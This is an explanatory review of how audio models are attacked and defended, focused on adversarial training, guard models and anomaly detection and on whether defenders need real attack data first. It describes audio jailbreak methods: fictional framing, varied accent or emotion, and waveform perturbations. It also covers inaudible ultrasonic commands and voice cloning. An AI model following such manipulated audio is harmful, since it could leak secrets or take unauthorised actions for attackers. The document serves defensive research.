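# Defending audio models before attacks are common: how much attack data adversarial training needs and how early anomaly detection can work

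## Attacks on audio models and the two kinds of defence

Audio models are machine-learning systems that take sound as input. Some transcribe speech, some check who is speaking, and the newest hold conversations. An attacker can alter the sound, often in ways a listener would barely notice, so that a model misinterprets it or misbehaves. Researchers call such sound adversarial audio. Defenders usually either train the model on attacked sound until it behaves properly (adversarial training) or build a detector that flags suspicious sound. Both methods usually start from examples of attacks, but defenders have none of their own if nobody has attacked their system yet.

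### Three kinds of model, and what their errors cost

A speech recogniser turns speech into text. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), an overview of attacks on voice systems, describes the usual steps. Software picks out the stretches that contain speech, filters out high frequencies and cuts the rest into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds. It then extracts the features of each frame that matter most to the human ear. A neural network converts those features into probabilities for each character, and a decoder searches for likely words. A wrong word in meeting captions is a nuisance, but if the recogniser controls a home assistant, an error can, in *SoK*'s example, trigger a bank transaction or unlock a door without the owner noticing.

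A speaker verifier checks whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. It shares most of that pipeline but has no decoder, and it outputs a score, which the operator compares with a threshold. It can lock out the rightful customer (a false non-match) or admit an impostor (a false match). NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a US government standard for authentication, require biometric systems to have a false match rate of at most one in 10,000 and recommend a false non-match rate below 5%. The false match figure assumes an impostor who does not try to imitate anyone. The standard sets these rates for biometrics in general, but it forbids voice comparison for authentication.

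A large audio-language model is a language model that takes sound as input without first transcribing it, which can preserve tone and emotion that a transcript would lose. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, divide it into an encoder that represents the sound, a projector that converts this representation into a form the language model can use, and the language model itself. Most of these models inherit their safety training from text, so their safeguards may not carry over to audio. Luo and colleagues warn that a model may refuse a harmful request in writing but comply with the same request when its sound changes. An audio jailbreak is a spoken or altered input that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. In a chat, the result is a harmful answer. For voice assistants that can use tools, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks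 in Large Audio-Language Models*, point to unauthorised actions and system commands.

### What an attacker changes

Feng and colleagues sort jailbreaks by where the attacker intervenes. Most jailbreaks change the words, how they are spoken or the waveform. To see the difference, suppose a family has told its voice assistant to keep a surprise party secret, and a child wants to know what is happening on Saturday.

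The child can change the words by asking for a story about a family just like this one, in which the hero discovers the Saturday plan. The request sounds normal, and it might work just as well if typed. Attackers who use this approach put a request inside fiction or role-play, hide it among innocent material, or read a written jailbreak aloud.

An attacker can also keep the wording of a request and change how it is spoken. An assistant that refuses a question asked in a flat voice may answer it when the speaker giggles or uses a different accent. Researchers have varied accent, emotion, age, gender, speaking rate and language in this way. These attacks are hard to detect because honest users differ in the same ways, and a defence that treats unusual voices as suspicious will wrongly flag honest users with unusual voices most often.

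The attacker's last option is to alter the waveform. The child plays a recording of "tell me a joke" with a faint hiss over it, and the assistant processes it as the question about Saturday. An attacker computes such a hiss by searching for a small change to the signal that pushes the model towards the desired output. Some waveform attacks need no search. Feng and colleagues note that reverberation, compression, a shift in pitch or background music can also alter a model's safety behaviour. A bad phone line and an attack may therefore look alike.

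*AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a defence against audio jailbreaks, uses nearly the same grouping. Two kinds of attack fall outside this grouping. Attackers with enough access can manipulate the model's internal representations of sound, and anyone who can tamper with the training data can plant a hidden trigger in it.

Waveform attacks succeed far more often when the attacker has full access to the model. Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) believed *SpeechGuard* was the first study of jailbreaking in unified speech and language models. Their attacks with full access succeeded 90% of the time on average, compared with 10% for attacks transferred from elsewhere, mostly from another model. Four years earlier, Abdullah and colleagues had found that computed attacks on speech recognisers almost never transferred, even between two copies with the same architecture, training data and random seed.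 That was reassuring for operators of closed systems, but Feng and colleagues cite later methods that transfer better.

### Synthetic voices and inaudible commands

Two neighbouring threats often appear in the same discussions and call for different remedies.

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes systems that imitate a person's voice. They read text aloud, convert one speaker's voice into another's, or clone a particular voice from a sample. The incidents the survey recounts fooled people rather than models. A UK energy company lost $243,000 in 2019 to a fake of its parent company's chief executive, and robocalls in 2024 imitated President Biden to reach primary voters.

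Synthetic voices can also fool speaker verifiers. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which 54 participants built defences against them. The organisers' own verifier had an equal error rate of about 5% against ordinary impostors and a much higher one against synthetic voices. (The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections are equally common.) A good clone resembles the target's voice, so catching it takes a separate check on whether the speech is genuine. Luo and colleagues advise testing the ability to verify speakers separately from the ability to detect fakes. The contest organisers also combined synthetic speech with adversarial filters, some designed to defeat the check for fakes and others to defeat the verifier. Even the least effective synthetic voice in the set became more dangerous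 with a filter added.

Inaudible commands exploit a fault in the microphone. *Light Commands* (2020) divides the commands in earlier work on voice-controlled devices into those that anyone nearby would notice, those that are camouflaged, and those that people cannot hear. In *Inaudible Voice Commands*, Song and Mittal (2017) controlled an Android phone and an Amazon Echo from two to three metres away, using sounds too high for people to hear that an imperfect microphone records as ordinary speech. *DolphinAttack* (2017) pursued the same idea. The recogniser receives a recording of a normal command and transcribes it correctly, so retraining it would not fix the fault in the hardware.

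### The two defences

Adversarial training changes the model itself. Trainers make or collect attacked versions of ordinary inputs, pair each with the output the model should give, and adjust the model's weights to make that output more likely. The right output is the correct transcript for a speech recogniser, rejection of the impostor for a speaker verifier, and refusal of a harmful request for a large audio-language model. Each adjustment shifts the model's weak points, so trainers often generate new attacks against the updated model and repeat the process. They also need to include harmless examples, because training on safety examples alone can make a model less helpful. Peri and colleagues added general instructions for this reason even in their ordinary safety training. In 2024 they considered that adversarial training required too much computation for language models, and instead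 added random noise to incoming sound to drown out the attacker's changes. Feng and colleagues list a 2025 study, co-authored by Peri, that did apply adversarial training to a speech-enabled language model, using synthesised harmful audio.

A detector checks each input without changing the model's weights. It can screen inputs before they reach the model and block those it flags, or it can read the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *AEGIS* reads the activations for a signal of risk that remains even when the model fails to refuse, and uses that signal to decide when to intervene. Developers can train a detector on both attacks and normal sound, in which case they need attack data, just as they would for adversarial training. Or they can use anomaly detection, which means fitting the detector to normal sound alone and flagging whatever departs from the pattern.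 This requires no attacks to build the detector, but testing it still does.

Some defences do neither, such as adding a cautious instruction to the model's prompt or pushing its activations towards refusal while it runs.

### Where attack data come from

Attack data are examples of attacks that defenders use to train or test a defence. Recorded incidents are real attacks, but a defender has to wait for them, and those that exist may concern a different threat. For example, recordings of the Biden robocalls would help build a detector of fake voices but would be of little use against a hiss aimed at a speech recogniser.

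Research groups also publish samples, but the number varies greatly by threat. The training set that Wang and colleagues describe has 163,560 synthetic utterances from just eight attack methods, about 20,000 each. The evaluation set uses 16 other methods, so contestants had to handle unfamiliar attacks, meaning kinds missing from the data they used to build their defence. Kinds included in that data are called known attacks. Researchers have had less to draw on for audio-language models. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey covering images, video and sound, found that most of the attacks had targeted models that take images, and that defences were often tailored to one class of attack.

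Defenders can also make the examples themselves by generating attacks from recordings or texts, called seed data. Peri and colleagues began with 390 harmful written questions and kept the 180 that two leading language models both declined to answer. They then collected recordings from 15 speakers in two audio qualities, which gave them 360 clips to attack. Feng and colleagues used a speech synthesiser to voice 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Neither starting set is large, but one seed can produce many attacks, so a large attack dataset may cover only a few different requests, voices or methods.

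### How to read the numbers

Suppose a defender puts a detector in front of a large audio-language model and tests the two together on 100 attacks and 1,000 normal clips, all harmless requests. The counts below are invented.

| Input | Detector flags and blocks it | Passes, model refuses | Passes, model complies | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 90 | 4 | 6 | 100 |
| Normal clips | 20 | 30 | 950 | 1,000 |

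The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Papers also call it recall or the true positive rate. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The term can be confusing in the literature on synthetic voices, where Wang and colleagues use "false alarm" for the reverse, a fake that the system accepts.

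The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted. Of the 100 attacks in the table, the detector blocked 90 and the model refused four of the remaining ten, so the rate is 6%. The detection rate alone would suggest 10%, because it doesn't account for the model's refusals. The success rate without the detector could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, because we don't know how the model would have responded to the 90 blocked attacks.

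Published attack success rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. In some tests, Feng and colleagues allowed 20 variants of each request and counted a success if any of them worked. If each try had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed about 64% of the time, so the reported rate would be nearly 13 times as high for the same model.

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. In the table, the model refused 30 of the 980 normal clips that reached it, about 3%. A user of the whole system would see 50 of 1,000 normal requests fail, or 5%, because another 20 were blocked before reaching the model. Feng and colleagues call the share of harmless requests refused the benign refusal rate, and in their tests a cautious instruction in the prompt raised it from 17% to 46%. This rate should be read alongside the attack success rate, because a defence that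 refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

Most detectors give each input a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which to flag it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the share of all pairs of one attack and one normal clip (100,000 pairs in this test) in which the attack has the higher score, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC cannot be calculated from the table, which records only one threshold. Two detectors with the same AUC can differ widely at the high thresholds that a busy service would need.

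Prevalence, the share of all inputs that are attacks, is 100 in 1,100 in this test, or about 9%. Wang and colleagues assume 5% for scoring. Prevalence would be far lower for a service that attackers have barely noticed.

Luo and colleagues describe the existing defences for large audio-language models as "primarily reactive". Whether defenders can act earlier depends on how much attack data adversarial training needs and whether anomaly detection can work before any such data exists.

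## The view that defences must follow attacks

One answer is that defenders cannot act early, because a defence learns from attacks and somebody has to suffer those attacks first. The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A learned defence needs examples of the attacks it is supposed to stop.
2. Those examples come from attacks in use.
3. A new attack differs from old ones, so examples of the old ones are not enough.
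4. Protection therefore arrives only after the new attack has spread.

According to the argument from prevalence, defenders have too few examples to learn from while an attack is rare, and by the time they have enough, the attack has already done harm.

Researchers who study synthetic speech share much of this view. In *Challenges in Protection against Deepfakes in Speech*, Pal, Juvela and colleagues write that detection has limited effect against people who mean to deceive, because the gap between real and synthetic speech is shrinking and detectors depend on "continual adaptation to advances in synthesis systems". They instead look at ways to alter genuine recordings in advance so that a cloning system makes a poor copy.

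Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *MicGuard*, support the first premise for a different threat: signals that reach a microphone by ultrasound, laser or electromagnetic interference. They note that most deep-learning detectors rely heavily on the quantity of attack samples in their training data, and that nobody could collect samples of every possible outcome. They built a detector from normal audio instead of concluding that defenders must wait.

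### Why more data may not catch up

Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, go further than either group. They list eight factors that vary in real recordings: the device, the surroundings, the transmission channel, the platform's processing, the speaking style, the language, the accent and the attacker's tool. If a detector needs clips for every combination of these factors, the total multiplies with each factor. With five settings per factor and ten clips per combination, it would need about 3.9 million clips, and a single new family of synthesisers would add another 780,000. Berisha and colleagues use the term "coverage debt" for the shortfall that grows because defenders add clips one at a time while the requirement multiplies.

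The sum assumes that nothing a detector learns from one combination helps it with another. Berisha and colleagues defend a similar assumption. A speech recogniser can apply what it learned on one microphone to the next, because the structure of speech stays the same. A fake-voice detector relies on small differences between real and synthetic speech, and these vary from one condition to another. Attackers can also choose which combination to use, so the worst-covered one matters more than the average.

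They also argue that real and fake recordings overlap as synthesis improves and phone lines add noise, so some errors would remain even if the training data included every attack. If that is right, waiting for an attack to spread doesn't fully solve the problem either. They recommend using detectors to flag suspicious audio for further checks, and advise against relying on them alone for payments or authentication.

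### Possible, published and common

The argument from prevalence tends to merge three stages of an attack. An attack is possible once somebody could carry it out, published once researchers have described it well enough for others to study or reproduce, and common once operators encounter it regularly.

The first premise requires examples of the attack, and anyone able to carry it out can produce some. The third premise concerns how the attack works, which doesn't depend on how many people use it. Only the second premise requires the attack to be in use, and the conclusion requires the attack to be common enough to supply a training set. Without the second premise, the argument shows only that defenders must know about the attack before they can build a defence. If researchers discover the attack first, that could be long before any criminal tries it.

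An attack can be published before any dedicated defence against it exists, as happened when *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) introduced a new attack. The argument from prevalence is hardest to rebut when attackers invent a method and keep it secret, because defenders can then neither collect examples of it nor make their own.

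### Ten years of unfamiliar synthetic voices

Researchers have long tested synthetic-voice detectors on attacks absent from their training data. Much of the evidence comes from ASVspoof, a series of public contests that began in 2015. The organisers supply real and synthetic speech for training, then test the entries partly or wholly on speech made with methods not used in the training set. Most results are equal error rates, where 50% is no better than guessing.

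*ASVspoof 2015* (Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2015) describes the first contest, in which entrants received fakes made with five synthesis methods. The test contained almost 200,000 fakes, made with those five methods and five more. Of the 16 entries, the one that did best on the unfamiliar methods had an error rate of 2% on them, four times its 0.5% rate on the known ones, but it still caught nearly all the fakes.

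Results were worse in the 2021 contest. Berisha and colleagues report that the best entry in the deepfake task improved over 42 days of development. On day 43 the final test introduced new attacks, compression and recording conditions, and the error rose above its level on the first day. In *ASVspoof 2021* (2021) the organisers attributed the gap to overfitting, because entrants had tuned their systems too closely to the practice data. The failure did not extend to the contest's telephone task, where the best error rate was 1.32%.

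Wang and colleagues ran the ASVspoof 5 contest, which tested detectors on 16 unfamiliar attacks, under two sets of rules. The best entrant restricted to the contest's own data had an error rate of 8.61%, while two established detectors that the organisers ran for comparison had error rates of 29% and 36%. The best entrant who could also use outside data and pre-trained speech models had an error rate of 2.59%.

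The team that scored 2.59% under the open rules scored 14.33% under the restricted rules. Another team scored 3.42% under the open rules and 26.17% under the restricted ones. A third team entered the open contest without a pre-trained model and scored 9.18% under both sets of rules. Pre-trained speech models learn mostly from large amounts of genuine speech, so much of the gain probably came from training on more genuine speech. But the open rules also allowed extra attack data, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

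Seven of the 16 test attacks added adversarial filters to synthetic speech, and the training data had no filtered examples. In their 2026 analysis of the contest, Wang and colleagues found that these attacks were generally harder to detect than plain synthetic speech. Under the open rules, the difference shrank greatly but did not disappear. That is encouraging for defenders against adversarial audio, but the filters were applied to synthetic speech, and a faint hiss added to a real voice might leave different traces.

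The word "new" in the third premise is also ambiguous, because an attack can be decades old in design and still be unfamiliar to a particular detector. In the analysis, the hardest attack to detect under the restricted rules came from MaryTTS, an old system that joins snippets of recorded speech, while the easiest came from two modern voice cloners. Under the open rules, the MaryTTS attack became one of the easiest to detect.

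### Recordings from the internet

Contest organisers control how they record and process their clips. In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) tested detectors on recordings made without that control. They rebuilt twelve detector designs, trained them on data from the 2019 contest, and collected 37.9 hours of internet recordings of 58 politicians and celebrities, of which 17.2 hours were fake. The detector with the lowest error rate on the contest's test, 1.2%, had an error rate of 37% on the internet recordings. The lowest error rate for any detector on those recordings was 33.9%, and many detectors did no better than guessing.

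New synthesis methods alone may not explain this drop, though people often cite it as evidence that detectors fail on them. The contest's test also contained methods missing from the training data, and the same detector had handled those well. The recordings differed too, since the contest used professional speakers in a studio, while the internet clips came from podcasts, speeches and video sites. When Müller and colleagues used all the 2019 contest data, including the test portion, to retrain the detector that did best on the internet clips, its error fell only from 33.9% to 33.1%.

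*Harder or Different?* (2024) tested four detectors to see whether they failed on Müller's recordings and the 2021 deepfake task because the fakes had become harder to detect or because they were different from earlier ones. It attributed the failures almost entirely to the differences. The clues that detectors had learned from one group of fakes did not carry over to the next. This supports the third premise, but it also suggests that a detector with the right examples, or with clues that carry over better, could do well.

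Newer detectors have since done much better on Müller's recordings. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven detectors on the 2019 contest, Müller's recordings and its own new collection. The new collection has 28 hours of audio in 14 languages, from seven social media platforms and 180 public figures. The table gives equal error rates for three of the detectors.

| Detector | 2019 contest | Müller's recordings | New collection |
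|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AASIST | 1.89% | 52.13% | 41.85% |
| AASIST with a pre-trained speech model | 0.15% | 7.25% | 49.40% |
| ML_SSLFG, also with a pre-trained model | 0.45% | 5.06% | 40.49% |

The second detector's only training examples of attacks came from the 2019 contest, as with Müller's detectors, yet its error on his recordings was 7.25%. Li and colleagues also distorted the training clips to add variety, so pre-training may not fully explain the result. Even so, the result counts against the claim that a detector needs examples of each new attack.

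Results on the new collection suggest the opposite. All eleven detectors had error rates between 40% and 50%, which makes them nearly useless on this data. The change of language may explain part of the drop, but not all of it, because ML_SSLFG had an error rate of 5% on Müller's recordings, all in English, and 45% on the English part of the new set. Newer synthesisers and the platforms' compression are other possible causes, but the study cannot separate their effects.

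Berisha and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the synthesiser's age on detection. They took published results for a strong detector on more than 160 sets of fakes, released between 2019 and 2024, and paired each set with nine collections of genuine speech. Errors were fairly low for fakes from 2019 and 2021, modest for 2022 and sharply higher for 2024. Detection worsened most on meetings, interviews and social media clips, and least on read speech. This is better evidence for the third premise than any single collection provides, because the same genuine speech appears in every year's comparison.

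But detectors also make errors on old fakes. For their 2026 analysis, Wang and colleagues asked the top five open-rules entrants to run their systems on earlier collections, and four agreed. The systems' error rates were 3.3% to 4.3% on the contest's own material. On five other collections the rates were 6.9% to 26.6%, all but one above 10%. Even on fakes from the 2015 contest, the rates were 10% to 12%. Progress in synthesis cannot explain high error rates on ten-year-old fakes when the same detectors do well on modern ones. The simpler explanation is that each detector had adapted to its own collection, including the recordings and the processing.

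Retraining helps detectors handle new attacks, within limits. *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that speech from newer synthesisers tended to lie further from the detector's reference data than speech from older ones. Further training on four or eight hours of new synthetic speech, the continual adaptation that Pal and colleagues have in mind, made the detector more robust to similar attacks. Simply adding more training data is less reliable. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) reports that adding the ASVspoof 5 training data to two other sets improved results on some tests but worsened them on others, including ASVspoof 5's own.

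### Adversarial audio outside the laboratory

Synthetic voices have caused documented harm in some cases, such as the fraud against the UK energy company, but the experiments on adversarial audio described so far used attacks that researchers made themselves. These experiments show that an attack is possible and, once published, that others could copy it, but not how often anyone uses it against a working system. Measuring that would take incident reports or operators' logs, and without them it is unknown whether adversarial audio attacks are rare or common.

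A lack of reported attacks would be weak evidence of safety. If a phone carries out an ultrasonic command, its log may show an ordinary command, because that is what the recogniser transcribed. An operator without a detector may therefore have no way to count such attacks, and might not notice when they become common.

The comparison with synthetic voices also has limits. Someone who clones a voice wants it to sound like genuine speech, and better synthesis removes the flaws that detectors rely on. A waveform attack has to change what the model does, so the audio must contain something that affects the model, even if a listener can't hear it. Whether detectors can find it has to be tested on waveform attacks, and can't be inferred from error rates for fake voices.

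### Do the examples have to come from attacks in use?

The second premise is the most open to dispute, and much of the evidence against it comes from the history of synthetic-voice detection. Researchers made the training fakes in the ASVspoof contests rather than collecting them from criminals. For ASVspoof 5, one group of contributors built synthesisers for the training set. A second group built the systems that produced the development and evaluation fakes, tested cloned voices on stand-in detectors and speaker verifiers, and used the results to tune their methods. Defenders can make attack data in this way as soon as they know an attack method.

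Fakes collected from the internet have not proved clearly better for training than fakes generated by researchers. Li and colleagues trained one detector design separately on eight datasets and tested each version on their new collection. Training on FSW, a dataset collected from four Chinese platforms, gave an error rate of 36.8%. Four researcher-generated datasets gave lower error rates, the lowest being 27.7%, and the other three datasets gave higher ones. FSW contains only Chinese speech, so the comparison is imperfect, and 27.7% is still a poor result. But these results don't support the idea that detectors must be trained on fakes already in circulation.

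Attacks collected from real use are also a biased sample, because people can collect only the ones they recognise. Müller and colleagues took their fakes from 219 clips that were openly presented as deepfakes, such as one of Donald Trump reading *Star Wars*. Li and colleagues accepted clips that carried an AI label or in which the speaker said something wildly out of character, and they left out doubtful cases. A plausible, unlabelled fake that fooled people would probably be missing from both collections. A defender who waits for attacks to spread may therefore collect mostly clumsy ones.

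Defenders can generate attack clips faster than they can find them, but this does not close the gaps in coverage. The number of combinations to cover grows just as fast, and defenders can only generate attacks that somebody has already thought of.

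## The view that defenders can make the attack data themselves

Defenders can generate attack data as part of adversarial training. They attack their own model, collect the examples that fool it, and train on them.

### The training loop

Suppose a defender wants to protect a speech recogniser against small changes to the waveform. Adversarial training goes like this:

1. Take a normal recording, say of someone saying "call the dentist", along with its correct transcript.
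2. Search for a small change that makes the recogniser fail. The training software calculates which changes to the waveform would increase the error, nudges the waveform that way, and repeats this several times while keeping the total change below a set limit. The recogniser might now output "call the tenant".
3. Adjust the model's weights so that the altered recording produces "call the dentist".
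4. Move on to the next recording and search again, using the updated model.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the whole procedure as one objective. For a training set of *n* examples, it is:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in S}\, L(x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i;\, \theta)$$

Here *x* is a normal input, *y* is the correct output, and the subscript *i* numbers the examples. The model's weights are θ, the change added to the input is δ, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. The loss *L* grows as the model's output gets further from *y*, and dividing the sum by *n* averages it over all the examples. The inner part (max) finds the allowed change that raises the loss most for each input. The outer part (min) finds the weights that keep the average of these losses as low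 as possible.

For an audio jailbreak, *y* is a refusal. Trainers may then search for the change that makes a compliant answer most likely and train the model to refuse the changed input.

If the loss is small for every change in *S*, no attack in *S* can fool the model. This guarantee covers only *S*, so a recogniser trained against faint noise may still fail when the speaker's accent changes. Even within *S*, the guarantee may not hold in practice, because a real search finds a very damaging change but not provably the worst one, and training may not bring the loss low enough. Mądry and colleagues' best network for small colour photographs still got 54% of them wrong under the strongest attack.

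The search has to start again after each update because the worst change depends on the current weights. Once the recogniser can transcribe the altered "call the dentist" correctly, more training on that alteration improves it little, but a slightly different one may still cause an error.

Random changes are a poor substitute for searching for attacks. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a network without adversarial training misclassified 89.4% of attacked images. Adversarial training cut the error rate to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 90%. Random noise seldom pushes an input in the direction to which the model is sensitive.

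### Rare attacks, plentiful examples

The adversarial training objective needs normal inputs, the correct outputs and a description of the allowed changes. It doesn't depend on how often attackers use an attack. A defender who goes through 1,000 recordings ten times will generate 10,000 attacked recordings, however many real attacks have occurred. This contradicts the second premise of the argument from prevalence, that the examples must come from attacks in use.

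Unlike most attackers, defenders also have full access to the model. Peri and colleagues' waveform attacks succeeded far more often with such access than without it, so defenders can make stronger attack examples than most outsiders could.

### Altered waveforms

*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) tested adversarial training on four speech recognisers in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. In its scenario, a company adapts a public recogniser to its own data and keeps the result private. The attacker uses the public model to compute changes to the speech audio, then uses them against the private one. Each change was limited to about a five-hundredth of the speech's power.

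The table shows average word error rates. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, so it can exceed 100%.

| Training | Normal recordings | Attacked recordings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

The attacks transferred well, unlike the ones Abdullah and colleagues reviewed. The private models started as copies of the public one, which probably helped, and any garbled transcript counted as a success.

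TransferBreaker combines changes computed on the public model with changes computed on both models together. It also penalises the private model if its internal representation of an attacked recording differs from the public model's representation of the clean one.

Nafez and colleagues trained some recognisers only on changes computed against the fixed public model, without regenerating examples against the current model. Across six combinations of language and recogniser, these had an average word error rate of 23% under attacks computed on that public model. The rate was 57% when an informed attacker trained a stand-in for the private model and computed the attack on that. Adding examples regenerated against the current model raised the first rate to 29% and lowered the second to 45%. A fixed target is therefore a good choice if the defender knows exactly which model the attacker will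 use, but risky otherwise.

Whether the training is worthwhile still depends on how common attacks are. TransferBreaker added 2.5 errors per 100 words on normal recordings and removed 64.8 per 100 on attacked ones. If all errors count equally, it lowers the average error rate only when attacks make up more than about 3.7% of recordings. But an attack that unlocks a door does much more harm than a wrong word in a caption, so a defender might reasonably accept the added errors even when attacks are far rarer than that.

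The strength of the attacks that defenders make also matters. *Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech System* (2024) covers attacks on systems that clone a voice from a sample. Models trained on the weaker of two attacks did much worse against the stronger one, while models trained on the stronger one resisted the weaker one 98% of the time. This training also caused some loss of performance on normal data.

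### Harmful requests read by a synthesiser

Some jailbreaks need no change to the waveform, so defenders can also start from existing collections of harmful written requests. A speech synthesiser can turn each request into many recordings in different voices. Feng and colleagues describe two test sets, JALMBench and AJailBench, built this way from written jailbreaks. Defenders can make training data the same way and also add waveform changes to the synthetic speech, as Alexos, Peri and colleagues did in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*.

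This method covers the wording attackers might use well, but covers their delivery less well. In Feng and colleagues' tests on ten undefended models, written jailbreaks read aloud succeeded 18% of the time. Attacks that varied the accent, emotion, speaking rate and similar features succeeded 46% of the time, although that figure allows several tries at each request. A defender who uses one synthesiser with a few neutral voices would leave out most of that variation.

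### Synthetic embeddings

Defenders can also make attack data without producing audio. *SEA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) needs only written examples because it directly creates embeddings, the sets of numbers that a model's encoder normally produces from clips. The model has to treat each embedding as a clip with the right content, but the embedding doesn't have to correspond to anything a person could hear.

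For the request "How do I pick my neighbour's lock?", a language model extracts the harmful phrase and replaces it in the text, leaving something like "How do I do this activity?" The software then starts from the embedding of a silent clip and prompts the audio-language model to say what activity the audio describes. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the embedding until the model answers that someone is picking a lock. A second question, about style, adds variety. The trainers then train the model on the neutral text and finished embedding, paired with a suitable refusal.

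Lu and colleagues used 3,000 written samples, of which 2,000 were harmful. Each audio embedding took about 12 seconds on one consumer graphics card, so the whole set took roughly ten hours. The procedure reached its target for 98% of the samples. When they reworded the question about the content, the model still gave the intended answer 97% of the time.

They then trained Qwen2-Audio, an open audio-language model, in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce a chosen answer, and direct preference optimisation teaches it to favour one answer over another. The table's middle column covers requests in which only the harmful phrase was spoken and the rest was text. The last column shows a score for general speech tasks, where higher is better.

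| Training | Average attack success rate | Harmful phrase spoken | Speech score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No added safety training | 20.2% | 24.1% | 5.47 |
| Fine-tuning, text only | 11.9% | 21.4% | 5.58 |
| Fine-tuning with SEA | 2.3% | 1.7% | 4.87 |
| Preference optimisation, text only | 16.4% | 18.9% | 5.58 |
| Preference optimisation with SEA | 4.9% | 3.2% | 5.57 |

Text-only training barely reduced failures when the harmful phrase was in the audio, while training with synthetic embeddings nearly eliminated them. Preference optimisation gave slightly less protection than fine-tuning but preserved the model's general ability. The audio tests used synthetic speech, sometimes preceded by white noise, and none used perturbations optimised against the model. The results therefore show that synthetic embeddings can teach a model to refuse harmful content in audio, but not whether the model would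 resist a waveform attack.

### Guard models trained on constructed attacks

Defenders can also use attack data they make themselves to train a guard model, a separate model that checks each request before the main model answers. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one for attacks that mix several sounds. The harmful part might be a background sound, part of a conversation between several people, or speech that overlaps with innocent speech. The guard examines the audio and any accompanying text together.

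The guard's training set contains about 30 hours of audio in 10,373 samples, of which 8,545 are harmful and 1,828 harmless. A language model wrote new harmful instructions, and a synthesiser produced the speech. Most of the harmful samples (6,640) use overlapping speech, and the other two kinds have fewer than 1,000 each. For each kind of attack, the researchers kept the test fair by excluding any benchmark that had inspired the training prompts for that attack.

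In the detailed results, SALMONN-Guard had an overall attack success rate of 11.3%, although the paper's abstract gives about 20%. The rate was 92.8% for the open model the researchers built the guard from and 66.8% for Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the overlapping speech and background sounds, an attack counted as successful if the model failed to recognise the audio as harmful. The guard raised no false alarms on 400 harmless clips, though a true rate of a little under 1% could produce the same result.

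Those tests used the same three kinds of attack as the training set. Yang and colleagues also tried two kinds the guard had not been trained on, and these succeeded against it 0% and 3% of the time. This is encouraging, but these attacks were much weaker to begin with, succeeding only 23% and 33% of the time against the original open model.

### Attacks the defender has not thought of

The main objection to making attack data is that defenders can make only the attacks they have thought of. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a paper on speaker verification, argues that nobody can list every possible adversarial sample and that a detector trained on the known ones may learn their peculiarities. Similarly, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, found that speech recognisers trained on altered waveforms resisted most waveform attacks but had word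 error rates near 70% under a kind of change their training had not covered.

Guard models can also work much better against some attacks than others. Feng and colleagues tested one called VoiceShield, which cut the success rate of written jailbreaks read aloud from 17.6% to 0.4%. The success rate of attacks that varied the accent, emotion and other features of the voice fell only from 45.8% to 44.1%. VoiceShield also raised the share of harmless requests refused from 17% to 31%.

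Training on one attack can make a model worse at resisting others. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) trained versions of an image classifier to resist small pixel changes, then tested them on 18 other kinds of attack. Most were less robust to those attacks than the original classifier.

### Training on internal disturbances

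Casper and colleagues' answer is to disturb the model's internal state instead of its input. Attacks that look or sound very different may cause similar disturbances inside the model. If so, a model that behaves well under those disturbances could resist an attack that nobody has built yet. The method is called latent adversarial training, and its objective differs from the usual one only in where the change is added:

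$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The first part of the model, *f*, turns the input *x* into an internal representation, and the remaining part, *g*, turns that representation into an output. The disturbance δ is now applied to the representation, and ε limits its size. As before, θ covers all the weights. Some of these disturbances could never result from a real input, so the training may prepare the model for failures that no attack could cause. Casper and colleagues accept this because disturbing the representation also lets them prepare the model for failures when they don't have an input that triggers them.

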